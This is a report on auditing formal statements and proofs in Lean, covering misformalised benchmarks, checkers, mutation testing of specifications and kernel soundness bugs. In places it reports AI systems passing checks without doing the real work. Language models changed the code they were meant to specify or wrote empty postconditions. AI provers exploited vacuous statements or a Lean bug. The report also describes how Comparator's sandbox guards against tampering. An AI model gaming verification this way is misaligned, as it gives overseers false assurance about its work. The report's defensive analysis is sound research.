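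They chose a human auditor because AI reviewers might miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the statements. They had some evidence for this concern. In FATE-H, a separate collection of 100 algebra problems, M2F failed on a statement that was unprovable as written, and several language models, including GPT-5.2 Pro, had not flagged it. An expert confirmed the fault after M2F's failed attempts helped locate it. The AnnalsChallenge audits used newer models and checked human-written statements, so the two results are compatible.

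### Why 511 fixes are not an error rate

Browning and colleagues report that the Formal Conjectures library contained 3,604 formalised statements on 2 October 2026 and had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations. The ratio of fixes to statements, 14%, does not measure the share of statements that are wrong or ever were.

The figure of 511 is a count of repairs. One statement may need several, and one repair may cover several statements. Contributors can only fix the faults they find, and they are more likely to find them in problems that many people or AI systems attempt. A neglected statement may be wrong for years without adding to the count. The library has also kept growing, so contributors have had less time to correct recent statements. A carefully audited library could easily have more fixes than one that nobody checks.

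Even the totals depend on what people count. Firsching and colleagues give 291 fixed cases and 7,559 statements, a ratio of about 4%. But the 7,559 include more than 2,700 small test statements and supporting facts, many of which check that definitions behave as expected. Getting an error rate would require thoroughly auditing a random sample of statements and counting the faulty ones.

The library's statements have an advantage over those that arrive with a proof, because human reviewers with relevant expertise check every contribution, usually before anyone has formally proved it. This leaves little room to shape the statement to suit a particular proof. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomial maps, a formal proof of the statement already in the library confirmed the counterexample.

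### Erdős problem 124

Faults in the original problem are the hardest for an auditor to catch, because even a perfect translation preserves them. In November 2025, Aristotle produced a Lean proof of Erdős problem 124 that exposed such a fault.

The problem is about writing whole numbers as sums of distinct powers. Erdős and three co-authors posed it in a 1996 paper, and he repeated it in two problem collections in 1997. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős omitted a key hypothesis. Without it, the answer follows from Brown's criterion, a known test for whether every whole number is a sum of distinct terms of a sequence.

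Nobody noticed for 28 years. Thomas Bloom put the problem on his website and moved on without seriously trying to solve it, as he told the Lean community in the thread that Nguyễn and colleagues started. Contributors to Formal Conjectures then wrote it in Lean and introduced a new fault, an unintended extra assumption. Boris Alexeev, a mathematician working with Harmonic, gave this statement to Aristotle, which found a proof within hours. The extra assumption did not matter because the proof never used it.

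The proof's shortness was a warning sign. Someone posted a brief explanation in ordinary language, and Bloom compared the difficulty to that of a competition problem. He added that the solution appears to have no bearing on the harder version in the 1996 paper. The proof showed that the question was too easy, which no reader of the statement had shown in 28 years, but it took someone who knew the earlier paper to recognise what had happened.

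Checking the Lean text against the website would have revealed the extra assumption but not the missing hypothesis. Finding the missing hypothesis required comparing all three of Erdős's texts or trying to solve the problem. Firsching and colleagues now regularly run AI provers on the library's statements, and people who inspect the results mostly find misformalisations.

Trying to formalise a question can also expose a gap in it. In its original wording, the question in Erdős problem 978 was whether a polynomial of degree k takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. Several attempts to write this in Lean showed that it needed more conditions. For example, the answer is trivially no if one such power divides every value of the polynomial. The website now includes the missing conditions.

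### How FrontierMath Erdős chose its statements

FrontierMath Erdős is a benchmark of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. According to Adamczewski and Bloom in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom picked the conjectures from 652 open problems on his website, choosing those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

Bloom made several decisions that reduce the risk of a repeat of problem 124. Where Erdős's wording allowed several questions, he chose the one that best captured the spirit of the problem, which was usually the hardest. Fifty of the 68 statements come from the Formal Conjectures library, and where it had several Lean versions of a problem, he chose the most representative. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each for faithfulness. Adamczewski and Bloom do not describe a fresh line-by-line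 audit of the 50, which had been through the library's own review.

The choice of version also mattered in an earlier project, in which an AI agent from Google DeepMind attempted all 353 Erdős statements then in Formal Conjectures and resolved nine. The nine statements came from seven problems, of which Adamczewski and Bloom count only four as unambiguously resolved. One of the other three uses the word "density", which has several technical meanings. The agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and the claim is still open under a third.

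The benchmark's results provide some evidence that its statements are sound. GPT-6 Astra resolved 5 of the 68 conjectures across all attempts, and completed 172 attempts on 56 of the others without resolving any. If a slip had made those statements trivially true or false, a strong prover would probably have proved or disproved them. The attempts provide much less evidence about statements that are incorrectly formalized but still hard. Bloom has read the proofs of the five resolved conjectures closely enough to write informal explanations of them, which is a more demanding check than reading the statements.

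### How well people read temporal logic

None of these audits used planted errors to measure how many the auditors missed. The closest controlled experiments concern temporal logic, a family of languages that engineers use to specify how hardware, software and robots should behave over time. Its main operators include "always", "eventually" and "until".

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people on specifications for a simple game of capture the flag in which the opposing players never moved. Each specification restricted what the blue team could do. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met it would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it. Each participant judged 30 cases and received extra pay for correct answers.

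The average score was 45%. Random guessing among the three answers would have scored 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. Participants were usually right about the valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. For an auditor, this is the worse error, because it lets unintended solutions through.

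Translating the symbols into English did not significantly improve the scores, although participants preferred it. The difficulty was in working out what the rules allowed. Thirteen participants said they were familiar with formal methods, the field that includes specification and proof. Greater familiarity went with somewhat higher scores, but these thirteen were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that described formal specifications as understandable to humans. None had tested this on anyone except its own authors.

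In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied people with more training. Two of the team had attended a research talk in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic, and neither he nor the rest of the audience noticed. The team gave translation tasks to university students taking a logic course and to 29 researchers who had used the language before. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

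| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula from an English description | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". Suppose the green light must be on whenever the red light is. Without "always", the formula applies only at the first moment. A system could meet the requirement then, violate it later, and still be correctly proved to satisfy the formula.

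These results carry over to specialist audits only in part. Most of Siu and colleagues' participants had no training in formal methods, the task was new to all of them, and they had to reason about every possible plan without a source text to compare with. Siu and colleagues decline to predict real-world performance from the participants' scores. An auditor of mathematics can check the paper, consult its authors and test special cases in Lean. The 15% error rate among the surveyed researchers reading formulas is a closer comparison, though the formulas were only a line long and the survey was unpaid.

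Experience reduces errors but does not eliminate them. Siu and colleagues describe earlier work by Vinter and colleagues in which computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language, sometimes relied on everyday shortcuts instead of logic. Years of experience predicted their accuracy better than the type of training did. The tendency to approve also resembles that of the students in Zhang and colleagues' repair experiment, who accepted most of the wrong patches. The 45% may not apply to specialists, but AnnalsChallenge provides direct evidence that they miss errors too.

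### Hours per statement

Hardly anyone reports how long an audit takes or what it costs. Firsching et al., Ospanov et al., and Wang et al. don't report the hours spent per statement. Adamczewski and Bloom don't either, although they record the cost and working time of every successful AI attempt to the nearest dollar and hour.

AnnalsChallenge comes closest to reporting auditing time. Its seven-person team completed fifty statements in ten months, or about one every six days, but that time includes writing the statements and adding missing definitions to Mathlib. Browning and colleagues do not report how many people worked on a statement at once, or for how long, so the six days can't be converted into hours of auditing.

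The one useful measurement for very small formulas comes from 2021, when Greenman and colleagues' students took a median of 93 minutes to answer 19 questions, or about five minutes each, including any idle time. Some questions required a translation, and others required only judging whether a formula fitted a given sequence of events. A research theorem with unfamiliar definitions must take far longer than a one-line formula, but none of these sources reports how much longer.

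## Automated checks on formal statements

Computers can screen thousands of formal statements before a specialist reads any of them. The checks that take the least compute only warn about risky expressions. Others try to refute a statement or derive a contradiction from its assumptions, and some use a language model to compare it with the original text.

### Warnings about known traps

Mathematicians leave some expressions undefined, but Lean's functions have to return a value for every input. Dividing by zero therefore gives 0 in Lean, as does taking the square root of a negative number. The natural numbers have no negatives, so natural-number subtraction also gives 0 for 2 − 3.

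One problem in FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 Lean problems, turns a true claim into a false one. M is the set of numbers of the form a² + 1, and N is the set of numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. In ordinary arithmetic, N contains all of M and also 1. The Lean version uses natural numbers, where subtraction stops at 0, so b² − 4b is 0 when b is 1, 2 or 3. Every number in N is then at least 5, but M still contains 2, so the claim that N contains M is false.

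Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote static checkers that look for such traps in the statement itself. When a statement subtracts one natural number from another, a checker tries to prove from the assumptions that the result can't be negative, and warns if it can't. In the FormalMath problem, it would have to prove that 4b is never greater than b², which is false for b = 1.

A checker can warn about a correct statement. The rule a/c + b/c = (a + b)/c holds in Lean even when c is 0, because both sides are then 0, but a checker would still warn about the division. Checkers also fail to detect some safeguards, such as a variable type that allows only positive numbers.

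To remove false warnings, Ammanamanchi and colleagues showed each warning and the surrounding code to a language model. They tested this on 55 warnings from the ProverBench collection, 42 of which they had judged genuine. GPT-5.2 classified 82% correctly for 18 cents, only slightly better than the 76% from keeping every warning, and it dismissed 7 of the 42 genuine warnings. Across the whole collection, it cut the warnings from 427 to 277. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that this removed no known genuine problem, but the genuine warnings it dismissed in the labelled sample suggest that it removed some unknown ones.

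### Counterexamples and contradictions

Trying specific values is another check that takes little effort. Suppose a statement claims that n − 1 is less than n for every natural number n. A search that tries n = 0 finds a counterexample, because 0 − 1 is 0 in Lean's natural numbers, and 0 is not less than 0. Lean can confirm the counterexample, so nobody has to judge whether the statement is false.

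Ammanamanchi and colleagues' search tries small cases, such as the whole numbers from −10 to 10, so it would miss the counterexample to the cube root problem in miniF2F, an irrational number near −143.6. It also can't test the problem about M and N, which compares two sets and has no variable to fill in. An early version of CombiBench, a collection of 100 combinatorics problems, included the statement that any 997 points in a plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints between them, without requiring that the points be different. A person might think of putting all 997 points in the same place, which leaves one midpoint, but a search through small numbers would be unlikely to find that case.

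If the assumptions contradict each other, no counterexample exists, because no values satisfy them. A vacuity checker therefore ignores the conclusion and tries to derive a contradiction from the assumptions. It easily catches x < 0 and x > 0, but real cases can be less obvious. Another early CombiBench statement concerned an endlessly repeating word with shortest period N. The Lean version expressed "shortest" as the condition that no number smaller than N is a period. But 0 counts as a period in Lean, since shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and a language model used the contradiction to prove the olympiad problem in a few lines.

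The vacuity checker uses simple proof methods, so a clean result is weak evidence that the assumptions are compatible. An example that satisfies all of them is much stronger evidence. Trying to prove in Lean that the repeating word "aabaab…" satisfies the CombiBench assumptions would have revealed the problem with 0.

### What the checkers found in 13 collections

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their checkers on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in total. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a certificate that lets a machine confirm the fault. The table shows some of the versions.

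| Collection | Problems | Findings | With certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, corrected | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, a Lean 4 version from November 2023 | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| miniF2F, the same version after later fixes | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| miniF2F, Harmonic's version | 485 | 74 | 0 |

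Dividing 4,833 or 398 by the number of problems does not give an error rate, because one statement can cause several findings and the totals count related versions separately. Two of the 13 versions contain the same miniF2F statements, split differently into training and test problems, and another is a subset of FormalMath.

Half of the 398 certificates (199) are for axioms in ProverBench, which are claims that Lean accepts without proof. If a problem file declares an axiom, a solver may be able to cite it instead of proving the theorem. That is a serious fault in a test, but it doesn't show that anyone mistranslated the mathematics. Another 79 certificates are counterexamples.

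The number of warnings is a poor guide to quality. For the same version of miniF2F, certified faults fell from 13 to 6 between the two dates, while total findings rose from 79 to 135. Human revision doesn't remove every certified fault. The two miniF2F versions that Ospanov and colleagues released after their audit still had eight each.

### Vacuity checks in hardware design

Hardware engineers dealt with vacuous statements long before AI systems wrote proofs. They use model checkers, programs that explore every state a design can reach and test whether a temporal logic formula always holds. The formula "every request eventually receives an acknowledgement" passes vacuously if the design never sends a request.

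By 2001, Beer and colleagues at IBM had published an efficient way to detect vacuous passes. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes their experience that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. Beer and colleagues also said that vacuous passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the model of its surroundings. The 20% figure seems to be a rule of thumb from IBM's own projects, and it applies to first runs, before engineers have corrected anything.

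The detection method changes part of the formula to make it harder to satisfy, then runs the model checker again. If the formula still passes, that part had no effect on the result. The same idea would expose the mistyped theorem about infinitely many primes, with its condition "if p is prime, then p is greater than n". Replacing "p is greater than n" with something false leaves the statement true, because p = 4 isn't prime and so still satisfies the condition.

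IBM's method changed only one part of each formula. Purandare and Somenzi (2002), in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, changed every basic part in turn. They tested this on a multiplier circuit in which IBM's method had found no problems. One formula required the output to be valid whenever the inputs were, and 20 of its 24 altered versions still passed. These passes revealed two faults, an input signal that the model never set and an overflow that could corrupt part of the result. The passes also showed that the output was valid whatever the inputs were, so the formula could have been stronger.

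The finer check also produced some unhelpful reports. For a textbook puzzle about philosophers sharing chopsticks, it reported vacuous passes that showed only that the same requirement could be written more briefly. IBM's "always" therefore does not hold for the finer check, although Purandare and Somenzi found that most of its reports led to better verification. The extra machine time was small because their algorithm evaluates all the altered formulas together and reuses shared results.

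Vacuity checking has since become standard in commercial model checkers, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026). The paper describes no equivalent for the tests and commands used to decide whether an AI agent has finished its work. Such a test can also pass for the wrong reason, for example when nothing runs because of a mistyped file name.

### Trying to prove the opposite

If testing small values finds nothing, an automated prover can try to prove the statement's negation. The prover disproves the claim about M and N by showing that every number in Lean's version of N is at least 5. Since 2 is in M, N does not contain M.

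A disproof shows that a formal statement is wrong, but not how many errors it contains. ProverBench includes a problem about whole numbers x and y with x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. It defines u as y − 2x and gives the general solution as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The Lean version never defines u, so u could be any whole number. It also requires the solution formula to hold for every n, although a general solution needs only some n for each pair. The original solution formula is also wrong, because it swaps x and u. A prover could refute the Lean statement using the undefined u alone, and fixing only that error would leave the theorem false.

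A failed attempt to prove a statement's negation provides little evidence about the statement, since the prover may be too weak. Trying to prove the negation also can't detect a statement that is true but weaker than intended. For example, the Lean version of the 1983 olympiad problem that omits the equality cases can't be disproved, because its inequality is correct.

False statements lower benchmark scores, while weak ones raise them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 unprovable statements from four collections, corrected them by hand, and gave both versions to two AI provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the corrected statements and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two.

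Weak statements inflate scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that the provers they tested did worse on ProofNet#, where people had repaired weakened statements, than on the original ProofNet. Goedel-V2's results on miniF2F's oversimplified problems showed that the effect can be large. A collection with both kinds of fault can have a plausible average score because the errors partly cancel.

### Asking a language model to compare the texts

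Finding omissions requires comparing the formal statement with the original text. A language model can do this for less than a long proof search costs, but its judgment lacks the certainty of a disproof.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested several models on 92 problems, most of them from places where earlier reviewers had documented errors. For each problem, they asked six separate questions about different kinds of error, such as missing content, wrong definitions and mistranslation. This gave 552 answers per model.

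| Model | Recall | Precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | 0.91 | 0.24 | $6.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | 0.87 | 0.30 | $13.71 |
| Gemini Flash without extended reasoning | 0.80 | 0.28 | $0.48 |

In this table, recall is the share of real errors that the model reported, and precision is the share of its reports that were right. GPT-5.2's figures imply that there were about 84 real errors among the 552 questions. The model missed about eight of them, and about three-quarters of its roughly 320 reports were false. Answering "no error" every time would have found none of the errors but would have been right on about 85% of the questions, compared with 55% for GPT-5.2.

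Precision was low partly because of how the test was scored. The model had to name the right kind of error, so an alarm counted as false even if the statement was faulty in some other way. A person following up such an alarm might still find the real fault.

Detection varied widely by type of error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured it with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.57 on wrong definitions and 0.51 on missing or extra content, but only 0.18 on mistranslations. GPT-5.2 scored 0.15 on mistranslations and 0.10 on errors in the original problem. A missing condition is often visible when the problem and the Lean code are side by side, but noticing a mistranslation requires working out what the code means.

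Newer models may do considerably better, since they found mistakes in AnnalsChallenge that specialists had missed.

Another approach breaks the comparison into smaller steps. In *FYAN*, Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a language model first lists the objects, assumptions and claims in the original text, before it is given any Lean. It then pairs each item with its counterpart in the formal statement. If the text requires x > 0 and x < 1 but the Lean version has only x > 0, the second condition has no counterpart, and ordinary code records an omission. The code also grades the whole statement by its worst match, so many good matches can't offset a serious mismatch.

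One miniF2F problem shows why this can help. It gives the sum of the first five terms of an arithmetic series with terms a + kd as 70, and the sum of the first ten as 210. Because of a misplaced bracket, the Lean version summed only the a's and added a single kd after the sum. A model that compared the two versions in one step accepted the Lean version, whereas Fyan found the mismatch and gave the example a = 28 and kd = −70, which satisfies both Lean equations but not the original ones.

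Fyan can also miss a wrong definition even when it has retrieved the information needed to catch it. In an algebra exercise about 2 × 2 matrices, "ideal" means a set that absorbs multiplication from both sides. Mathlib's term "Ideal" requires this only from the left, which makes the exercise's conclusion false. Fyan had retrieved Mathlib's definition but approved the statement, because none of its steps required comparing that definition with the textbook's.

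If a trusted formal version already exists, a program can instead try to prove that the new statement and the trusted one imply each other. This avoids relying on a model's assessment, but it rejects some good statements. Zhao and colleagues found that BEq⁺, a widely used tool of this kind, could fail to match a statement to a copy that differed only in the name of one structure it declared. They also found a trusted version that was unfaithful to the source.

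### Errors in the yardstick

Researchers test these tools on statements that experts have labelled. The test set ConsistencyCheck has 859 pairs of informal and formal statements from miniF2F and ProofNet. Zhao and colleagues sampled 150 pairs that the experts had labelled consistent and 150 labelled inconsistent. They compared Fyan, running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with a single question to the same model.

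The researchers then rechecked all 300 labels under a stricter rule, which allows only differences that a reader can see at a glance are harmless. Claude Opus 5.5 screened the pairs without seeing the old labels or the tools' verdicts, and the researchers confirmed each decision. They moved 56 of the 150 "consistent" pairs to "inconsistent" and none in the other direction.

| Labels | Method | Inconsistent pairs caught | Consistent pairs rejected |
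|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Single question | 123 of 150 | 8 of 150 |
| Original | Fyan | 131 of 150 | 39 of 150 |
| Revised | Single question | 131 of 206 | 0 of 94 |
| Revised | Fyan | 160 of 206 | 10 of 94 |

Revising the labels changes which method looks better overall. The single question's accuracy fell from 88% under the original labels to 75% under the revised ones, while Fyan's stayed at 81%.

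Most of the 56 changes are disputes about the standard. In 36 pairs the formal statement is equivalent to the text, but showing this takes an argument. Another 12 depend on a reading or assumption that the text doesn't state. For example, an exercise claims that every normal operator on a complex inner-product space has a square root. The Lean version adds the condition that the space is finite-dimensional, which the textbook assumes throughout but the exercise doesn't mention. Someone formalising the textbook would probably want that condition, but Fyan rejected the statement for including it.

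The remaining eight pairs are not equivalent, so about 5% of the "consistent" labels were wrong even under a generous standard. One pair concerned two permutations, σ and τ, that move no element in common and cancel each other out. The Lean version also required exactly one of them to move each element. Permutations that cancel out must move the same elements, so the assumptions contradict each other and the statement that experts approved is vacuous. A check that takes much less work than expert review is designed to find this kind of fault.

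Zhao and colleagues built Fyan around the same strict rule that they used for relabelling, so the revised results favour it. But they had also told the single-question model to apply that rule, and it still accepted 48 of the 56 relabelled statements. Under the original labels, Fyan's lead in catching errors depends largely on ten cases in which it failed to produce a valid verdict. Zhao and colleagues counted these as rejections. If they were counted as acceptances, Fyan would catch 124 of the 150 inconsistent pairs, one more than the single question.

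Fyan cost about 0.15 yuan (two US cents) per statement, roughly 20 times as much as the single question. Zhao and colleagues accept the extra false alarms because each one only sends a statement back for another automatic attempt, whereas later proofs may build on an error that gets through. That argument is weaker when a person must handle the alarms.

### Changing the code to test its specification

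Specifications for verified software have the same weakness as theorem statements, but they come with a program that can help test them. A specification usually has a precondition, which defines the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which defines what must be true of the output. Mutation testing makes small deliberate changes to the program and runs the verifier to check whether each altered version, or mutant, still meets the specification. If a mutant that behaves differently from the original program passes, the specification is too weak to distinguish them.

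In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) applied this to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. One of their programs was meant to return every item common to two lists. Its specification required every returned item to be in both lists, but did not require every shared item to be returned. After they deleted the lines that add items to the result, the program always returned an empty list and still passed verification.

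Amaral and colleagues' tool created 118,458 mutants of 794 programs. On average, a program's specification caught 82% of its mutants. To find out why others survived, one person spent eight hours examining 284 survivors in 24 files. Seventy-seven of them revealed five weak specifications. Another 157 behaved exactly like the original program, so no specification could have caught them, and 50 were unclear. The review took about an hour and a half for each weak specification found. At the same speed, examining all 11,035 survivors in methods with postconditions would take about 310 hours. They expect developers to check new code a little at a time, which would spread this work out.

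AI-written specifications need such checks because a verifier will accept empty ones. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) had six language models and two older tools write specifications for Java methods, and 14,936 of the results passed verification. Of these, 3,395 (22.7%) had no postcondition, so they required nothing of the output. Language models wrote 3,261 of them. In 840 cases (5.6%), a language model had changed the code it was supposed to describe. A simple program can detect both faults by looking for a postcondition and comparing the code before and after. The share of verified specifications with no postcondition also depended on the prompting approach. It was about a third for two of the approaches and 2.6% for another.

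Specifications can also be weak without being empty. One Java method swaps the case of a letter, so "a" becomes "A". The AI-written postcondition required only that a lower-case letter produce some capital letter, which allows "Q" every time. The precondition also excluded valid inputs such as "+". A mutation score of 0.36 showed that something was wrong, but not which part to fix. The score could not reach 1 even for a perfect specification, because two of the 33 mutants behaved like the original.

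Misu and colleagues' tool alters outputs rather than code. It takes correct input–output pairs from a trusted program, makes a few wrong versions of each output, and has the verifier try to prove that the specification allows or forbids each output, correct or wrong. If the verifier can prove neither, the tool leaves the case out. Only 35.6% of the verified specifications accepted most correct outputs and rejected most wrong ones. This figure is rough because the tool's overall verdict matched that of two human raters on 67 of 100 specifications. Coding agents that received the tool's results while working wrote adequate specifications for more tasks, judged by tests they had not seen.

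Other researchers choose the wrong outputs more deliberately. *SpecRL* (2026) has a language model propose plausible mistakes, such as results that are off by one. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) alters a trusted program to find inputs on which a faulty version would give a different answer. But an altered output can still be correct. If a function may return the position of any copy of the largest number in a list, a good specification should accept the position of every copy. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) warns that mutation testing can reject good specifications in such cases.

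All these methods compare the specification with a program, so they can't detect a mistake that both share. If the program implements the request incorrectly and a language model writes the specification from the code, the specification may describe the wrong behaviour precisely and catch every mutant. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) instead compares formal versions that AI agents wrote independently from the same text, and uses mutation as an additional check. If two versions disagree, at least one differs from the text or the text is ambiguous, but two versions can also agree because both agents made the same mistake.

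## Checking the proof and the proof checker

Audits and automated checks can show that a formal statement is right, but not that Lean was right to accept its proof. Many of Lean's users assume that it was. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) describe in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* how AI systems proved properties of cryptographic code for an Ethereum Foundation project. They write that the kernel checks every proof, so "AI output cannot compromise soundness". A proof assistant is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Two months later, Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs that allowed such proofs.

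### What the kernel guarantees

Most of the text in a Lean proof is instructions, such as to simplify an equation or search the library for a useful theorem. The front end, a large program, carries out these instructions and produces a fully explicit proof in a small formal language. The kernel then checks every step of the explicit proof. If the front end produces a bad step, the kernel should reject it, so the worst result of most front-end bugs is a failed proof.

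The kernel guarantees that the formal statement follows from Lean's logical rules and the axioms the proof uses. Lean has three standard axioms, but anyone can add more, even false ones. The Overreacted tutorial *The Math Is Haunted* adds the axiom 2 = 3, and Lean then accepts 2 = 3 as a theorem without reporting an error. Lean also treats "sorry", the placeholder for an unfinished part of a proof, as an axiom. A reviewer can have Lean list the axioms behind any theorem and look for unfamiliar names.

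Some proofs need calculations that are too long for the kernel. Lean can compile such a calculation into machine code, run it and accept the answer, but the reviewer then has to trust the compiler as well. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company, while trying out a code-review tool with GPT-5.6, found a text function whose compiled version could disagree with its logical definition. That mismatch was enough to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The kernel was not at fault. Lean records compiled computation as an extra axiom, so the list of axioms would have shown that the proof relied on it.

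A Lean file can also contain programs that run while Lean compiles the file. Mathematicians use these programs to create their own notation and proof tools. A dishonest submitter could use one to alter files on the reviewer's computer, including Lean itself. Reviewers therefore need a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can change.

### How Comparator decides

The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, built a tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs, originally for a series of AI mathematics competitions. According to the documentation of Lean's *Comparator*, the requester supplies a trusted file that states the theorem without proving it, and the solver supplies a file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator then takes these steps:

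1. It compiles each file in a sandbox and exports the contents as data.
2. It checks that the theorem's statement is identical in the two files, along with every definition the statement depends on.
3. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms the requester permits, normally the standard three.
4. It runs the solver's exported file through the kernel from the beginning.

Comparing the definitions stops a solver from, say, redefining "prime" to make a theorem about primes trivial. The last step is necessary because a program in the solver's file could have bypassed the kernel during compilation.

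Adamczewski and Bloom used Comparator for FrontierMath Erdős and also separated it from the AI system. Each ran in its own isolated container, and only the text of the proof passed between them, so the AI system would have gained nothing by tampering with its own copy of Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom call an accepted proof definitive, but say they still have to trust the kernel, the sandbox and Comparator itself.

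The documentation adds some conditions. The requester must trust the library files that the statement imports, and must not have compiled the solver's file on the same machine beforehand, because that could have altered the trusted file. This second condition is easy to break by accident, since it is natural to open an interesting proof in Lean. If the requester has left a definition blank for the solver to fill in, a person or another program must also check the answer, as with the blank in the corrected 1997 olympiad problem.

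Comparator's strictness also leads it to reject some good proofs. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited 635 published proofs of miniF2F problems from two AI provers. All 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used only the standard axioms, but 11 of the 197 from Kimina-Prover (5.6%) relied on compiled computation, which needs an extra axiom. Comparator would reject those 11 under its usual settings, although nothing suggests they are wrong. A requester can permit the extra axiom, but must then trust the compiler. The audit could not cover Goedel-V2 because its "released proofs" were problem statements with placeholders instead of proofs.

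### The unfinished DeepSeek proofs

The best-documented case of an AI prover benefiting from a Lean bug involves DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which had solved a record 49 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from a university mathematics competition. Members of the Lean community began discussing the model in a chat thread on 30 April 2025 (Jiang, Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*). About twenty hours after the first message, Wang Jingting pointed out that two proofs in the appendix of DeepSeek's paper didn't seem to prove anything. Nine hours later, the group had traced the problem to a bug in Lean.

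Under certain conditions, the front end dropped an unfinished theorem without a warning. The kernel was not at fault, because it never received the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three affected proofs, one for a miniF2F problem and two for PutnamBench problems.

One participant re-ran all of DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, and reported no problems. Five minutes later, another participant pointed to an incomplete proof among them. The online version of Lean, which was newer, displayed a warning that version 4.9.0 had left out.

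Jason Rute, a researcher who works on AI provers, reviewed the checks that DeepSeek could have used (Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*). Compiling the whole project would have missed the bug. Replaying finished theorems through the kernel would also have missed it, because the unfinished theorem wasn't there to replay. Asking Lean for the theorem's axioms would have exposed the bug, because Lean would have reported that no such theorem existed. According to its documentation, Comparator looks for a named theorem in the solver's compiled file, so it should reject a file from which the theorem is missing, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues give this bug as an example of something Comparator does not address.

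By 5 May, four days after the diagnosis, Rute had reported that newer versions of Lean no longer had the bug. But it appeared again in August 2026, in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026). The study's proof-checking server was still running Lean 4.9.0, which was then about two years old. Its scan for unfinished proofs missed the bug, but an axiom check revealed it.

### The kernel bugs of 2026

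A bug in the kernel is more serious, because no later step in an ordinary Lean session checks the kernel's result. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version, during its lifetime. In early 2026, an AI-assisted search found seven soundness bugs in Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq. Lean's developers fixed their first kernel bug of that summer on 22 July.

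Patrick Hulin, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, found that Lean's kernel was missing a check on variables, according to Lean's 2026 release notes for version 4.32.1. Only a program running alongside the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect Comparator.

The next bug was discovered through a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published the Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker by Chris Bailey. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short derivation of a contradiction and reported the bug. Leonardo de Moura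 gives these dates in his *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) and adds that the developers had a fix ready one hour after the report. They released version 4.32.2 the same day.

Three days therefore passed between publication and report, but nobody believed the proof for that long. Max von Hippel, a formal methods researcher, writes that Kumar already knew about the bug and used it as a cheeky way to publicise his company, which relies on a different proof checker. According to von Hippel, everyone who reviewed the proof could tell that it was a cheat, and Claude also identified it as one.

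The two checkers had unrelated faults. Lean's kernel skipped a type check when handling certain nested definitions. Nanoda made that check but failed to verify a name elsewhere in the proof. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda fault, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan reported Lean's, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof on the day Kumar published it. Kumar thinks the overlap was a coincidence but can't rule out that his AI model had seen Chen's report. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2, the kernel bug, unlike Hulin's, could be exploited even through Comparator.

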